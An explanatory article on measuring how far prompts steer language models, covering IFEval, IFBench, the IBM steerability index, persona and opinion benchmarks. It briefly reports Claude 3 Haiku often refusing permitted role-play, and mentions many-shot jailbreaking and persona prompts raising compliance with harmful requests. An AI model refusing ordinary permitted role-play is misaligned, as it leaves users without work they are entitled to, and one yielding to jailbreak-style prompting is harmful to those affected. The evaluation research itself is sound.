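# Methods for measuring the steerability of language models

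## What steerability is and how it differs from following instructions

Steerability is how much people can direct a language model's behaviour through the text they give it. Users may describe a person to imitate, list principles, request a political or moral stance, set a tone, or state a rule that overrides others. A full account of steerability covers how far the model's behaviour moves, how closely it matches what the user wanted, and how wide a range of requests has any effect.

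Researchers study steerability because one model serves many people with different purposes. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by pluralism. If a model is to represent many value systems and cultures instead of one average preference, somebody has to check that it can adopt them. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by more everyday uses, such as simulated survey respondents, artificial users who test software, and assistants that act for a particular person.

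Steerability is similar to instruction following, for which most developers already publish scores. But a model can satisfy nearly every instruction on a standard test and still be hard to steer.

### The parts of a measurement

A chat model usually receives a system prompt, typically supplied by whoever deploys the model, followed by the user's prompt. The steering instruction, the text meant to direct the model, can go in either. Miehling and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt, which begins with "You abide by the following principles:" and continues with one or more statements, such as that it is important to do a thorough job.

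The model then receives a probe question, which is a question or task that reveals whether the steering took effect. In the same experiment, the probe question is whether the model would say a new statement, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks. The target is the behaviour that the steering instruction calls for, written so that it can be compared with the output. Here the target is "no", because a conscientious person would reject the statement. A scorer then compares the model's answer with the target, and a simple rule is enough for yes/no answers.

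Evaluators most easily leave out the model's default behaviour, which is how it answers the same probe questions without a steering instruction. Defaults depend a lot on how developers train assistants. A model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, mostly using example answers written by people and human ratings of the model's own answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, traces many habits to this second stage, because the people who write the examples stick to an idealised pattern of correct, readable and tidily formatted answers.

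*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's default behaviour matters. The researchers steered Google's Gemma 2 9B towards various targets and had another model score how strongly the output expressed each target, from 0 to 4. With a prompt, the average score was 2.87 on broad sentiment targets, such as high enthusiasm, and 2.57 on very narrow ones, such as including the word "hooray". Without steering, the averages were 1.40 and 0.00. The prompt therefore added more on the narrow targets (2.57 points) than on the broad ones (1.47 points), even though the narrow targets' final scores were slightly lower.

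Probe questions differ in how closely they resemble the steering instruction. Those of Miehling and colleagues are close enough that a model can answer them by matching one statement against another. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting a complete profile of an invented person, with hundreds of attributes, in the system prompt and then giving the model an errand that never mentions the trait under test. For example, a model whose profile includes a vegan diet has to order a meal from a mock restaurant site, and the scorer checks what is in the cart.

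A response can be scored by a rule, a human reader or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. Rules are cheap and repeatable but can only check what a program can detect. Human readers can assess tone or sincerity, but they are slower, cost more and may disagree with each other. LLM judges can assess the same qualities faster than people, but their mistakes distort the score. *Inverse IFEval* compared its first judge with human experts and found it right 88% of the time. Choosing a separate judge for each type of instruction and writing fuller scoring directions raised that to 98%. At the lower accuracy, about one verdict in eight is wrong, which can hide the gap between two good models. Huang and colleagues used rules for 3,033 of their 3,865 checks and kept the LLM judge for free dialogue.

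### Instruction-following accuracy

Instruction-following accuracy is the share of explicit, checkable instructions that a model satisfies. Zhou, Lu and colleagues gave the measure its standard form in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), usually known as IFEval. To avoid judgement calls, such as whether an answer has a funny tone, they used 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify. These include word counts, required and forbidden words, a fixed closing phrase, writing entirely in lower case and a ban on commas.

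They built 541 prompts by attaching one to three of these instructions to a basic request, such as writing an essay. They used a language model to remove impossible combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts. They then edited every prompt by hand. The rephrasing guards against a model that is only used to one wording.

Evaluators can count passes by instruction or by prompt. A prompt passes only if the model follows every instruction in it. Suppose one prompt contains three instructions, of which the model follows two, and another contains a single instruction, which it follows. The model passes three of four instructions, or 75%, but one of two prompts, or 50%.

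Zhou and colleagues also check each response in two ways, strict and loose. The strict check tests the response as written, which causes some unfair failures. If the instruction is to end an email with a certain postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, the formatting marks make a simple text comparison fail. The loose check therefore also tests versions with the formatting marks, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is") or the last line removed, in every combination. Including the original, this gives eight versions, and the response passes if any of them does. The loose check sometimes passes responses that should fail, since a response that exceeds a word limit may fit once a line is removed.

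IFEval gives four scores for the same outputs because it counts either whole prompts or single instructions, and judges each by a strict or a loose standard. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89% on the harshest measure, strict scoring of whole prompts, and 85.37% on the mildest, loose scoring of single instructions. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07% and 59.11% on the same measures, a difference of 16 points. An IFEval score is therefore hard to compare with others unless the variant is reported.

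IFEval is no longer much use for telling strong models apart. By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%, according to Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They suspected that developers had in effect trained for IFEval's 25 constraint types, and tested this with a successor, IFBench. It adds 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 prompts from previously unreleased conversations with real users. Responses are checked as in IFEval, with strict and loose variants. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Overfitting to the old constraints is the most likely explanation, since little else in the set-up had changed, though the new constraints are also harder in themselves.

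Scores have risen considerably since. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, the results page of an independent testing firm, listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The ranking does not follow general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported 75.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models of that time, although Claude Opus 4.7 was then three points behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributed this to laboratories putting their post-training effort into coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following as a by-product. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the firm's methods, now lists IFBench as a separately scored evaluation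 outside that index.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Passing an instruction-following test shows that a response meets the stated condition, but not that the instruction made the difference. One of the sample prompts that Zhou and colleagues print asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The response correctly passes, giving a name, a place and a year in about ten words. But hardly any model would write 487 words on this question even without the limit, so the pass is not evidence that the instruction shortened the answer.

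The same gap appears whenever a request matches what a model already tends to do. For example, two hypothetical models could be scored on a scale of formality from 0 (very casual) to 1 (very formal). *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) computes such a scale from the proportions of different parts of speech in a text. Each model writes the same set of texts three times, once without a steering instruction, once with a request to be formal and once with a request to be informal. The evaluator counts a score of 0.80 or more as "formal".

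| | Default | Asked to be formal | Asked to be informal | Passes "formal" at 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Yes |

A and B have the same pass rate on the request for formal writing, and A has the higher raw score, 0.95 against 0.85. But A would have passed without the instruction, because its default score is already 0.90. The request raised A's score by 0.05 and B's by 0.35. This comparison slightly understates A's response, since A had only 0.10 of the scale left above its default and moved half that distance, while B moved 0.35 out of a possible 0.50. The request for informal writing avoids this problem because A had 0.90 of the scale below its default. A's score still fell by only 0.05, to 0.85, which is the score B gets when asked for formal writing. B's score fell to 0.15. For practical purposes, only B responds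 to the request for informal writing.

Besides the starting point and the reverse request, a pass rate leaves out the degree of change and any changes to other properties of the text. If a user of model B wants a text slightly more formal than the default, at about 0.60, and gets 0.85, a yes/no test of "more formal" records a success even though the text is much more formal than the user wanted. The text may also have become longer or harder to read, which the user didn't request. Chang and colleagues call an error of degree miscalibration and an unrequested change a side effect. They measure both by treating the user's goal as a point in a space with several dimensions.

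In the IFBench paper, Pyatkin and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, rewarding it for each constraint that a program could confirm it had met. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests the general quality of responses. They give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. Many models prioritize the recipe and break the rule, while the models with the extra training tended to follow the rule at the recipe's expense. A checker that tests only the rule would score the second kind of answer higher.

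Steering also differs from instruction following in how much the prompt specifies. An IFEval prompt states the required behaviour, down to the number of words, while a steering prompt often leaves much of it unstated. A persona description implies thousands of choices but spells out few of them, and the user expects the model to work out the rest. Current models can do this quite well. Among the 20 model configurations that Huang and colleagues tested, the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. The models were less consistent across settings. When the researchers staged the same errand with the same persona as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program, the models passed all four versions between 37.9% and 64.3% of the time. A model may therefore follow a persona when answering a questionnaire but not when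 making a purchase, and a test in only one setting would miss this.

### Testing in opposed pairs

The formality example shows why an evaluator should test steering in opposed pairs, asking for a behaviour and then for its opposite, with the same probe questions each time. The two results differ by 0.10 for model A and 0.70 for model B. The default run is still needed to show how far a model moves in each direction. A third model that scored 0.80 by default, 0.85 when asked to be more formal and 0.15 when asked to be less formal would have the same spread as B, but nearly all of its movement would be downwards, and someone who needed it to be more formal would gain only 0.05.

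Miehling and colleagues built their benchmark this way, with one steering function for more of a trait and one for less. Some of the models they tested resembled model A. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answered questions on openness to experience almost entirely at one end of the scale before any steering, which left almost no room to steer it further in that direction. Across the six models, steering towards less of a trait generally worked better than steering towards more. A test in only one direction would have missed this asymmetry, and its result would have depended on which direction the evaluator chose.

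In one free-text example, Llama 3 8B was asked whether it often starts arguments. Without steering, it explained that it is a digital assistant and does not engage in arguments. With one agreeable principle in the system prompt, it said no and spoke of avoiding conflict. With one disagreeable principle, it said that it loved to stir the pot. The agreeable answer differs from the default mostly in wording, while the disagreeable one clearly shows that the system prompt had an effect.

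The probe questions also need balancing because some models tend to say yes. If every probe described a conscientious habit, a model that agreed with everything would look perfectly conscientious. Miehling and colleagues therefore mix statements that express the trait with statements that express its opposite. With equal numbers of each, weighted equally, a model that always says yes scores in the middle of the scale.

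A steerability test must also account for guessing. The questionnaire version of the vegan test has three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat, so an agent that chose at random would pass one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). For each trait, Huang and colleagues also set a contrast value that would lead a person to choose differently, and they reject tasks that an agent could pass while ignoring its persona. The guessing rate covers only random choice, so checking whether a model favours plant-based dishes by default requires running it without the persona, or with a meat-eater's.

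*Inverse IFEval* tests whether models can follow instructions that reverse the conventions of post-training. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, call for things like code without comments, advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, and deliberately wrong answers. Several models ranked lower on it than on IFEval. Scores for these 2025 models also varied sharply by convention. On the English questions, GPT-4.1 scored 82.93 for code without comments but 30.82 for deliberately wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 71.95 and 0.00. A single average would hide these differences. Because *Inverse IFEval* includes only the reversed instructions and IFEval uses different questions, part of the gap between the two benchmarks may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the models' default habits. Testing the same question with two opposite instructions would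 separate these causes.

Some targets, such as answering in French, have no natural opposite. An evaluator can instead use several alternative targets (answering in German or Swahili), as long as they also record which language the model uses when nobody specifies one.

### Three quantities with one name

Researchers use the word steerability for three different quantities:

- Movement from the default is how far a steering instruction shifts a model's behaviour away from what it does unsteered, which Miehling and colleagues express as a steerability index.
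- Distance from a goal is how far the output lies from the point that the user asked for, so that in the work of Chang and colleagues zero is the perfect score.
- Priority among conflicting instructions is how reliably a model follows the higher-ranked of two instructions that contradict each other, according to a ranking known as an instruction hierarchy.

How far a model shifts its output, how close it gets to the user's goal, and which instruction it follows when two conflict are different measures of steerability, and they need not agree. If the user wants a formality of 0.95, model A moves by 0.05 and hits the goal exactly. If the user wants 0.60 and model B responds with 0.85, it moves by 0.35 and misses by 0.25. Neither result helps predict what either model would do if the system prompt demanded formal writing and the user demanded slang. Calling one model "more steerable" than another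 therefore means little without specifying the measure.

The word "steerability" is also used in research on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on pairs of texts, one ending in the desired answer and one in the undesired answer, and averages the difference between their activations. The result is a steering vector, which the researcher multiplies by a chosen strength and adds to the activations while the model is working. A positive strength is meant to push the model towards the desired answer, and a negative strength away from it. The measured behaviour is the model's preference for the desired answer, calculated as its raw score (logit) for that answer minus its raw score for the undesired one. Steerability is the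 slope of the straight line that best fits preference against strength. If the preference is −1, 1 and 3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2. The preference at strength 0 is the model's default, and favouring the desired answer by default does not raise the steerability score.

Miehling and colleagues assumed in 2024 that editing activations generally influences a model more than prompting does. A later comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests the opposite overall. They combined scores for the target concept, following the question and fluency into one figure from 0 to 4. Gemma 2 9B averaged 3.10 with a plain prompt, 2.56 with the best of three activation methods and 0.81 with no steering. The ranking depended on the target. For broad personality traits, the model expressed the concept more strongly with two of the activation methods than with the prompt, while for exact wording two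 of the three had practically no effect. Editing activations also requires access to a model's internals, which most users of commercial models lack, so from here on steerability refers mainly to steering by text.

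## Measuring how far a persona prompt moves a model

A persona prompt describes someone for the model to act as. Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research built the most explicit measure of its effect. They place a model on a scale from 0 to 1 for each trait, without and then with steering, and calculate how much of the scale it has crossed. Later tests cover things this calculation leaves out, such as unusual combinations of traits, practical decisions and long conversations.

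### From statements to a position on a scale

The measurement uses first-person statements that Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They cover 133 traits and views, which Miehling and colleagues call dimensions. Each dimension has 500 statements that express it, such as "It is important to be kind" for agreeableness, and 500 that express its opposite, such as "I am cold and aloof". A separate model rated how likely each statement was to be labeled correctly, from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

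Miehling and colleagues kept the dimensions with at least 300 statements rated 0.85 or higher in each direction. That left 70, which they cut to 32 to save computing time. For each direction of each dimension, they set aside 100 statements for steering and 200 as probes, so a model never judges a statement it has just received as a principle.

To steer a model, the program adds k randomly drawn statements to the system prompt as principles, where k is the steering budget. It then asks a yes/no question, compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, and records the likelier one. The researchers also tried having models write their answers in a fixed format, but many models followed the format much less reliably once the system prompt contained principles. Comparing probabilities avoids that problem, but it only works if the model's provider reveals these probabilities.

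Answering "yes" to a statement that expresses the trait, or "no" to one that expresses its opposite, counts for the trait. The other two combinations count against it. Each answer has a weight of 2 × (c − 0.5), where c is the confidence in the statement's label, so a confidence of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.

The program adds the weights in favor of the trait to a number α and those against it to a number β. These define a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how plausible each value is for the probability of a trait-consistent answer, given the answers so far. Its mean is α / (α + β), and it narrows as answers accumulate. This curve is the model's evaluation profile for the dimension. A profile could in principle describe all dimensions jointly, but each statement has a label for only one dimension, so the benchmark treats them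 separately.

Suppose a model answers 50 probes, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 35 of its answers fit the trait. If α and β both start at 1, which treats every probability as equally plausible, α rises to 32.5 and β to 14.5, giving a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Miehling and colleagues used 50 probes per trial for their default profiles and averaged five trials. In a single trial, a shift of a few hundredths could easily be noise.

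### Steering capacity and the steerability index

Miehling and colleagues then use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart two profiles are. If each profile is a heap of sand spread along the scale, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. If one heap lies entirely at 0.70 and the other entirely at 0.85, the distance is 0.15.

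The calculation also needs two reference profiles. The top profile is the one a model would have if every answer fitted the trait, and the bottom profile is the one it would have if none did. With W for the Wasserstein distance, the definitions are:

- Steering capacity upwards = W(default, top)
- Steering capacity downwards = W(default, bottom)
- Steerability index upwards = [W(default, top) − W(steered up, top)] / W(top, bottom)
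- Steerability index downwards = [W(default, bottom) − W(steered down, bottom)] / W(top, bottom)

Single points are easier to work with than distributions. Suppose the top is 1, the bottom is 0, and a hypothetical model C has a default of 0.70, which moves to 0.85 when steered up and to 0.30 when steered down. Steering up reduces its distance from the top from 0.30 to 0.15, so the upward index is (0.30 − 0.15) / 1 = 0.15. Steering down reduces its distance from the bottom from 0.70 to 0.30, so the downward index is (0.70 − 0.30) / 1 = 0.40.

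Full beta distributions give practically the same result. The top profile lies to the right of all others, so probability mass only has to move in one direction, and the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the two means. The index therefore reduces to the change in the mean divided by the length of the scale. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model moved in the opposite direction to the one requested.

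The index's formula divides by the full scale, not by the model's capacity, so a model's default limits how high its index can be. Miehling and colleagues nevertheless describe the index as movement relative to a model's capacity and say that it allows a uniform comparison between models.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Steered up | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Steered down | 0.30 | 0.30 |
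| Capacity, up and down | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| Index, up and down | 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.04 and 0.65 |
| Share of capacity used, up and down | 0.50 and 0.57 | 0.80 and 0.68 |

Model D has the lower upward index, although it moves through more of the range available to it and ends closer to the top. No prompt could raise its upward index above 0.05. Defaults differ just as much between real models. On extraversion, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had a default of 0.505, so its upward index could reach about 0.50. Phi-3-mini had a default of 0.923, so its index could reach only about 0.08.

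The index is the right measure for comparing how much a prompt changes models' behaviour, because it expresses the change in the same units for every model. To compare how much models resist steering, the share of capacity is needed, because a model with no room left cannot move further even if it does not resist. But the share becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. Llama 3 8B had a default of 0.990 on political liberalism, with a standard deviation of 0.014. A rise to 0.995 would use half of its capacity and still be smaller than the measurement error.

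The sum of the two indices is the distance between a model's two steered positions. For model C, 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, which equals 0.85 − 0.30. The default cancels out, so the sum measures how wide a range the prompts can reach, regardless of where the model starts. Readers can calculate all of these figures if an evaluator reports the default and both steered positions.

### What the benchmark found in 2024

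Miehling and colleagues tested six small models, two each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. The developers have long since replaced all six, so the results mainly illustrate the method. With a single principle in the system prompt, the average upward index ranged from 0.05 for IBM's Granite 7B to 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B had an upward index of 0.22 and a downward index of 0.56.

The published table prints the second of these figures as −0.56. The minus sign only marks the direction of steering, because the formula gives a positive index for successful steering in either direction.

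"Positive" here means more of the named trait, whether or not the trait is desirable. The 32 dimensions include psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism as well as agreeableness and conscientiousness, so a high average upward index reflects becoming more callous as well as becoming kinder. Related dimensions are separate scales, not opposite ends of one scale. By default, Llama 3 8B scored 0.99 on political liberalism and 0.58 on political conservatism, because it also accepted many conservative statements.

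The asymmetry between directions looks different after accounting for capacity. Llama 3 8B's defaults average 0.75 over the 32 dimensions, which leaves three times as much room to move down as up. As a closer check, the next table compares the published indices for the two political dimensions with the average capacity that the published defaults imply.

| | Capacity up | Index up | Share used | Capacity down | Index down | Share used |
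|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 67% | 0.76 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Granite 7B | 0.23 | 0.05 | 22% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 23% |
| Granite 13B | 0.23 | 0.07 | 31% | 0.77 | 0.08 | 10% |

The first three models are about three times as steerable downwards as upwards by the index alone, but none of the four responds meaningfully better to downward steering when measured by the share of capacity used. Miehling and colleagues present skewed defaults and asymmetric steering as two separate limits on steerability, but on these dimensions the skew mostly explains the asymmetry. The model families still differ by share of capacity. The Llama models used about two thirds or more of theirs, while Granite 7B used less than a quarter, which is better evidence of resistance to steering than a low index.

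The researchers also plotted the index against k. More principles generally moved a model further. The more advanced models reached higher values and levelled off sooner, perhaps because they could infer the persona from the first few statements. But some curves fell in places, most clearly for Phi-3-medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a long list of principles resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, and that a defence against it could also block ordinary steering. They did not test this explanation. Because of these dips, the rest of a curve can't be inferred from the result for one value of k.

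Activation steering has a similar curve, with the strength of the steering vector in place of k and the slope of the fitted line as the measure of steerability. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) proposed this measure in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and fitted the line at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They also fitted a separate line for each test question. On several of their 40 datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, so stronger steering weakened the model's preference for the desired answer. Some of this variation depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or option B. Evaluators of persona prompts could also report the share of probes that move the wrong way, because an average can hide them. If seven out of ten probes move by 0.30 in the requested direction and three move by 0.20 in the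 other, the average is 0.15, the same as model C's upward index. To detect this, an evaluator has to use the same probes with and without steering and record how strongly the model prefers "yes" each time.

### Combinations of traits

The IBM benchmark labels each statement for only one dimension, so it can't show whether a model can hold several traits at once. People often combine traits that statistics would not predict. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The paper tests whether models can play such people.

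One study created personas by pairing a demographic group with an opinion, using Pew Research Center surveys to find the opinions on which two groups differ most. A liberal who favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is a congruous persona, and a liberal who supports higher military spending is an incongruous one. Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposed opinions each statement supported. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that support the requested opinion.

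Scores averaged 9.7 points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. The gap was largest for political personas (92.5% for congruous, 75.9% for incongruous), smaller for race (89.1% and 81.2%) and smallest for gender (82.8% and 78.1%). GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100% on congruous political personas but 83.5% on incongruous ones.

As a control, Liu and colleagues also requested each opinion without naming a group. The political average was then 91.6%, almost the same as for congruous personas, so the models could express these opinions well enough. They failed when the group label suggested the opposite view, sometimes stating the stereotypical opinion instead of the requested one.

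The score is a pass rate with no default subtracted. Liu and colleagues recorded each model's default answer to the original survey question, but it barely predicted the results. Models were easier to steer towards the opinion they had chosen in the survey only 51.5% of the time, which is about chance level. An evaluator who wants a default for written statements should therefore collect written statements rather than multiple-choice answers.

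AgentPersonaBench, the benchmark of everyday errands by Huang and colleagues, tests combinations of traits on newer models. Some of its 2,460 tasks check one trait and others check three. In one three-trait task, the persona is a programmer who indents by two spaces, avoids error handling and never writes comments, and a script checks the code for all three habits. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.6% of single-trait tasks and 80.6% of three-trait tasks, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna fell from 74.4% to 45.7%.

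Luna's drop is weak evidence that several traits overload a small model, because most of it follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model keeps each trait 74.4% of the time and the traits are independent, it will keep all three 0.744³ = 41% of the time, which is slightly below Luna's actual result. Astra's result is more surprising, since the same calculation predicts 58%. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task test different traits, and Huang and colleagues say that showing that combining traits lowers performance would require matched versions of the same task. Across six OpenAI models, 71% to 88% of failed multi-trait tasks still passed at least one check, so the persona usually had some effect even when the model failed the task.

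### From sounding like a person to deciding like one

A model can also give convincing answers about a persona without acting on it, and most persona tests judge the answers. The best-known of these tests, *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses GPT-4o to choose settings that suit each of 200 invented personas and to write questions for those settings. A cowboy, for example, gets questions about life on a farm. Each persona gets 50 questions, ten for each of five tasks, for a total of 10,000. The tasks cover what the persona would do, why it would do it, how it speaks, whether it sticks to its stated attributes, and whether it avoids toxic replies to provocation. Two LLM judges score each answer from 1 to 5, guided by a sample answer for each score, and the PersonaScore is the average over all tasks.

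In the 2025 version of the study, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first among ten models with a score of 4.51, while Llama 3 8B and the far more capable GPT-4.1 both scored 4.49. Claude 3 Haiku came last with 3.64 because it often refused to play a role, responding that it was an AI assistant without personal experience.

The toxicity task rewards polite answers even from a persona who would plausibly be rude, so part of the PersonaScore measures safety and can penalize fidelity to the persona. Claude 3 Haiku, the model least likely to adopt a persona, scored 4.94 on this task. Without it, the small Llama 3 8B would narrowly rank first, averaging 4.43 to GPT-4.1's 4.37. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better at personas, but the scale may also be too coarse to show a difference, since eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51. The PersonaScore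 also doesn't subtract a baseline for the model's default answers, so it measures how well an answer fits the persona but not how far the prompt moved the model.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) also objects that a model can keep up a persona's voice without ever correctly predicting that person's decisions. PersonaGym does include questions about what the persona would do, but its judges see only a description of the action.

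AgentPersonaBench checks the action itself. Its profiles mention a trait without stating it as a principle to follow, so the model has to recognise when the trait matters. In one task, the persona distrusts social media and has to set up the home screen of a new phone. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 operated the phone without trouble but installed apps for photo sharing and public feeds. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, passed by choosing an encrypted notes app and a weather app.

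How well a trait carries over into action depends on the trait and the setting. In chat, a scripted partner keeps tempting the persona to give in, so the scores reflect resistance to social pressure as well as understanding of the persona. The median model acted on a persona's tastes in food 81.2% of the time on questionnaires but only 49.3% in chat, and for sports the rate fell from 66.7% to 34.4%. Values, attitudes to risk and health habits carried over much better, with medians of at least 71.4% in every setting.

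A model's average pass rate can stay nearly the same while its results on individual tasks change. Huang and colleagues compared 140 single-trait tasks that were available in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 85.0% as questionnaires and 85.7% as chats, but its result differed between the two on 27 tasks. Some of these differences are random variation. When the researchers ran two other models three times on the full benchmark, two runs of the same model agreed on only 74% to 92% of individual tasks, although the pass rates in each setting had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. A single run is therefore enough to rank models whose pass rates are several points apart, but not to determine which personas a model can play.

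### Broad requests and exact wording

Persona requests also differ in how much they specify. SteerEval, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the broadest target is to express autonomy, the middle one is to do so by presenting decisions as the model's own, and the narrowest is to include the word "self-authored". The benchmark has eight targets at each level in each of three areas (personality, sentiment and language features), or 72 in total. The researchers rewrote the test questions so that their wording would not hint at the target.

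On personality, as on sentiment, a plain prompt moved Gemma 2 9B furthest from its default at the narrowest level, exact wording. It raised the target score by 2.12 points out of 4 at the broadest level, 2.23 at the middle level and 2.82 at the narrowest. Xu and colleagues' summary that control often gets worse at finer levels applies mainly to editing activations.

Prompting can also work poorly on narrow language targets, such as including a particular abbreviation. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 1.89 on these targets. Adding three pairs of example answers, each with one that met the target and one that didn't, raised the score to 2.86. The low first score was therefore partly due to the prompt, and anyone who tested only that prompt would have wrongly attributed all of it to the model.

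### How long a persona lasts

All the IBM results come from a single exchange, but a tutor or companion has to stay in character for much longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured how well models stay in character over more than 100 rounds of conversation. They gave seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personas of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations, the user interviews the character about its life and opinions, and in the others, the user makes ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

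Generating a new long conversation for every test question would take too much compute, so the researchers generated each conversation once, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points, and placed the resulting openings before the test questions. The first opening is empty, which reproduces the usual single-exchange test. A long conversation can change a model's behavior even without a persona, so they did the same with models that had no persona and could compare each result with the default at the same point in the conversation.

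The characters faded in both types of conversation, and faster when the user made ordinary requests. The models' knowledge of the character, style of speech and consistency all declined. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also searched for words and phrases that distinguish answers with a persona from answers without one, and found 41% fewer after the full conversation than at the start. No conversation filled more than about 73% of its model's context window, so the models had not run out of space.

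These results suggest that a persona fades over a long conversation and the model returns to its default behavior, rather than becoming erratic. Other tests showed the same drift. At first, models with a persona answered general requests less well than models without one and were more likely to comply with harmful requests. In the interviews, both differences shrank as the conversation went on. An evaluator who measured only answer quality would see an improvement while the persona was fading.

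Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. The study's user messages were fixed in advance, so they didn't respond to what the model said, and famous fictional characters may be easier to play than an ordinary person. One of the researchers checked 250 of the LLM judge's ratings and found substantial agreement overall, but agreement on the quality of general answers was barely better than chance. The finding about characters does not depend on those ratings.

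The steerability index can measure this kind of fading if the evaluator repeats the default and steered runs at several points in a conversation. Suppose model C's default score stays at 0.70, while its score under a downward prompt rises from 0.30 in the first round to 0.50 after 100 rounds. Its downward index has then fallen by half, from 0.40 to 0.20.

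## Measuring whether a model takes on requested opinions and values

A persona description usually tells the evaluator what the model should do. If it describes a vegan, for example, the evaluator knows which foods the model may put in a shopping cart. When a user asks a model to answer as Republicans would, to care strongly about tradition, or to reason like a Kantian, the evaluator needs outside evidence of what Republicans think, how strongly a text expresses a value, or what a Kantian would consider relevant. Researchers have used opinion polls, online communities, ranked texts and philosophers' checklists. The choice affects the result, because the same behaviour can pass by one standard and fail by another.

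### Matching a group's survey answers

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked panels of Americans, usually thousands per poll. For each question, they calculated the share of respondents in each of 60 demographic groups who chose each answer. For a model, they took the probabilities of the answer letters, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the others to add up to 1.

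They compared the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, W, which the steerability index also uses. They numbered the N answer options in the order of the survey, so that confusing "a great deal" with "a fair amount" costs less than confusing it with "not at all". For one question:

alignment = 1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. To steer a model, the researchers named the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical reply, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Their steerability score is:

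steerability towards a group = average over all questions of the highest alignment among the three prompts

The following example uses invented numbers for one question with four options.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Model, default | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
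| Model, survey answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Model, biography | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
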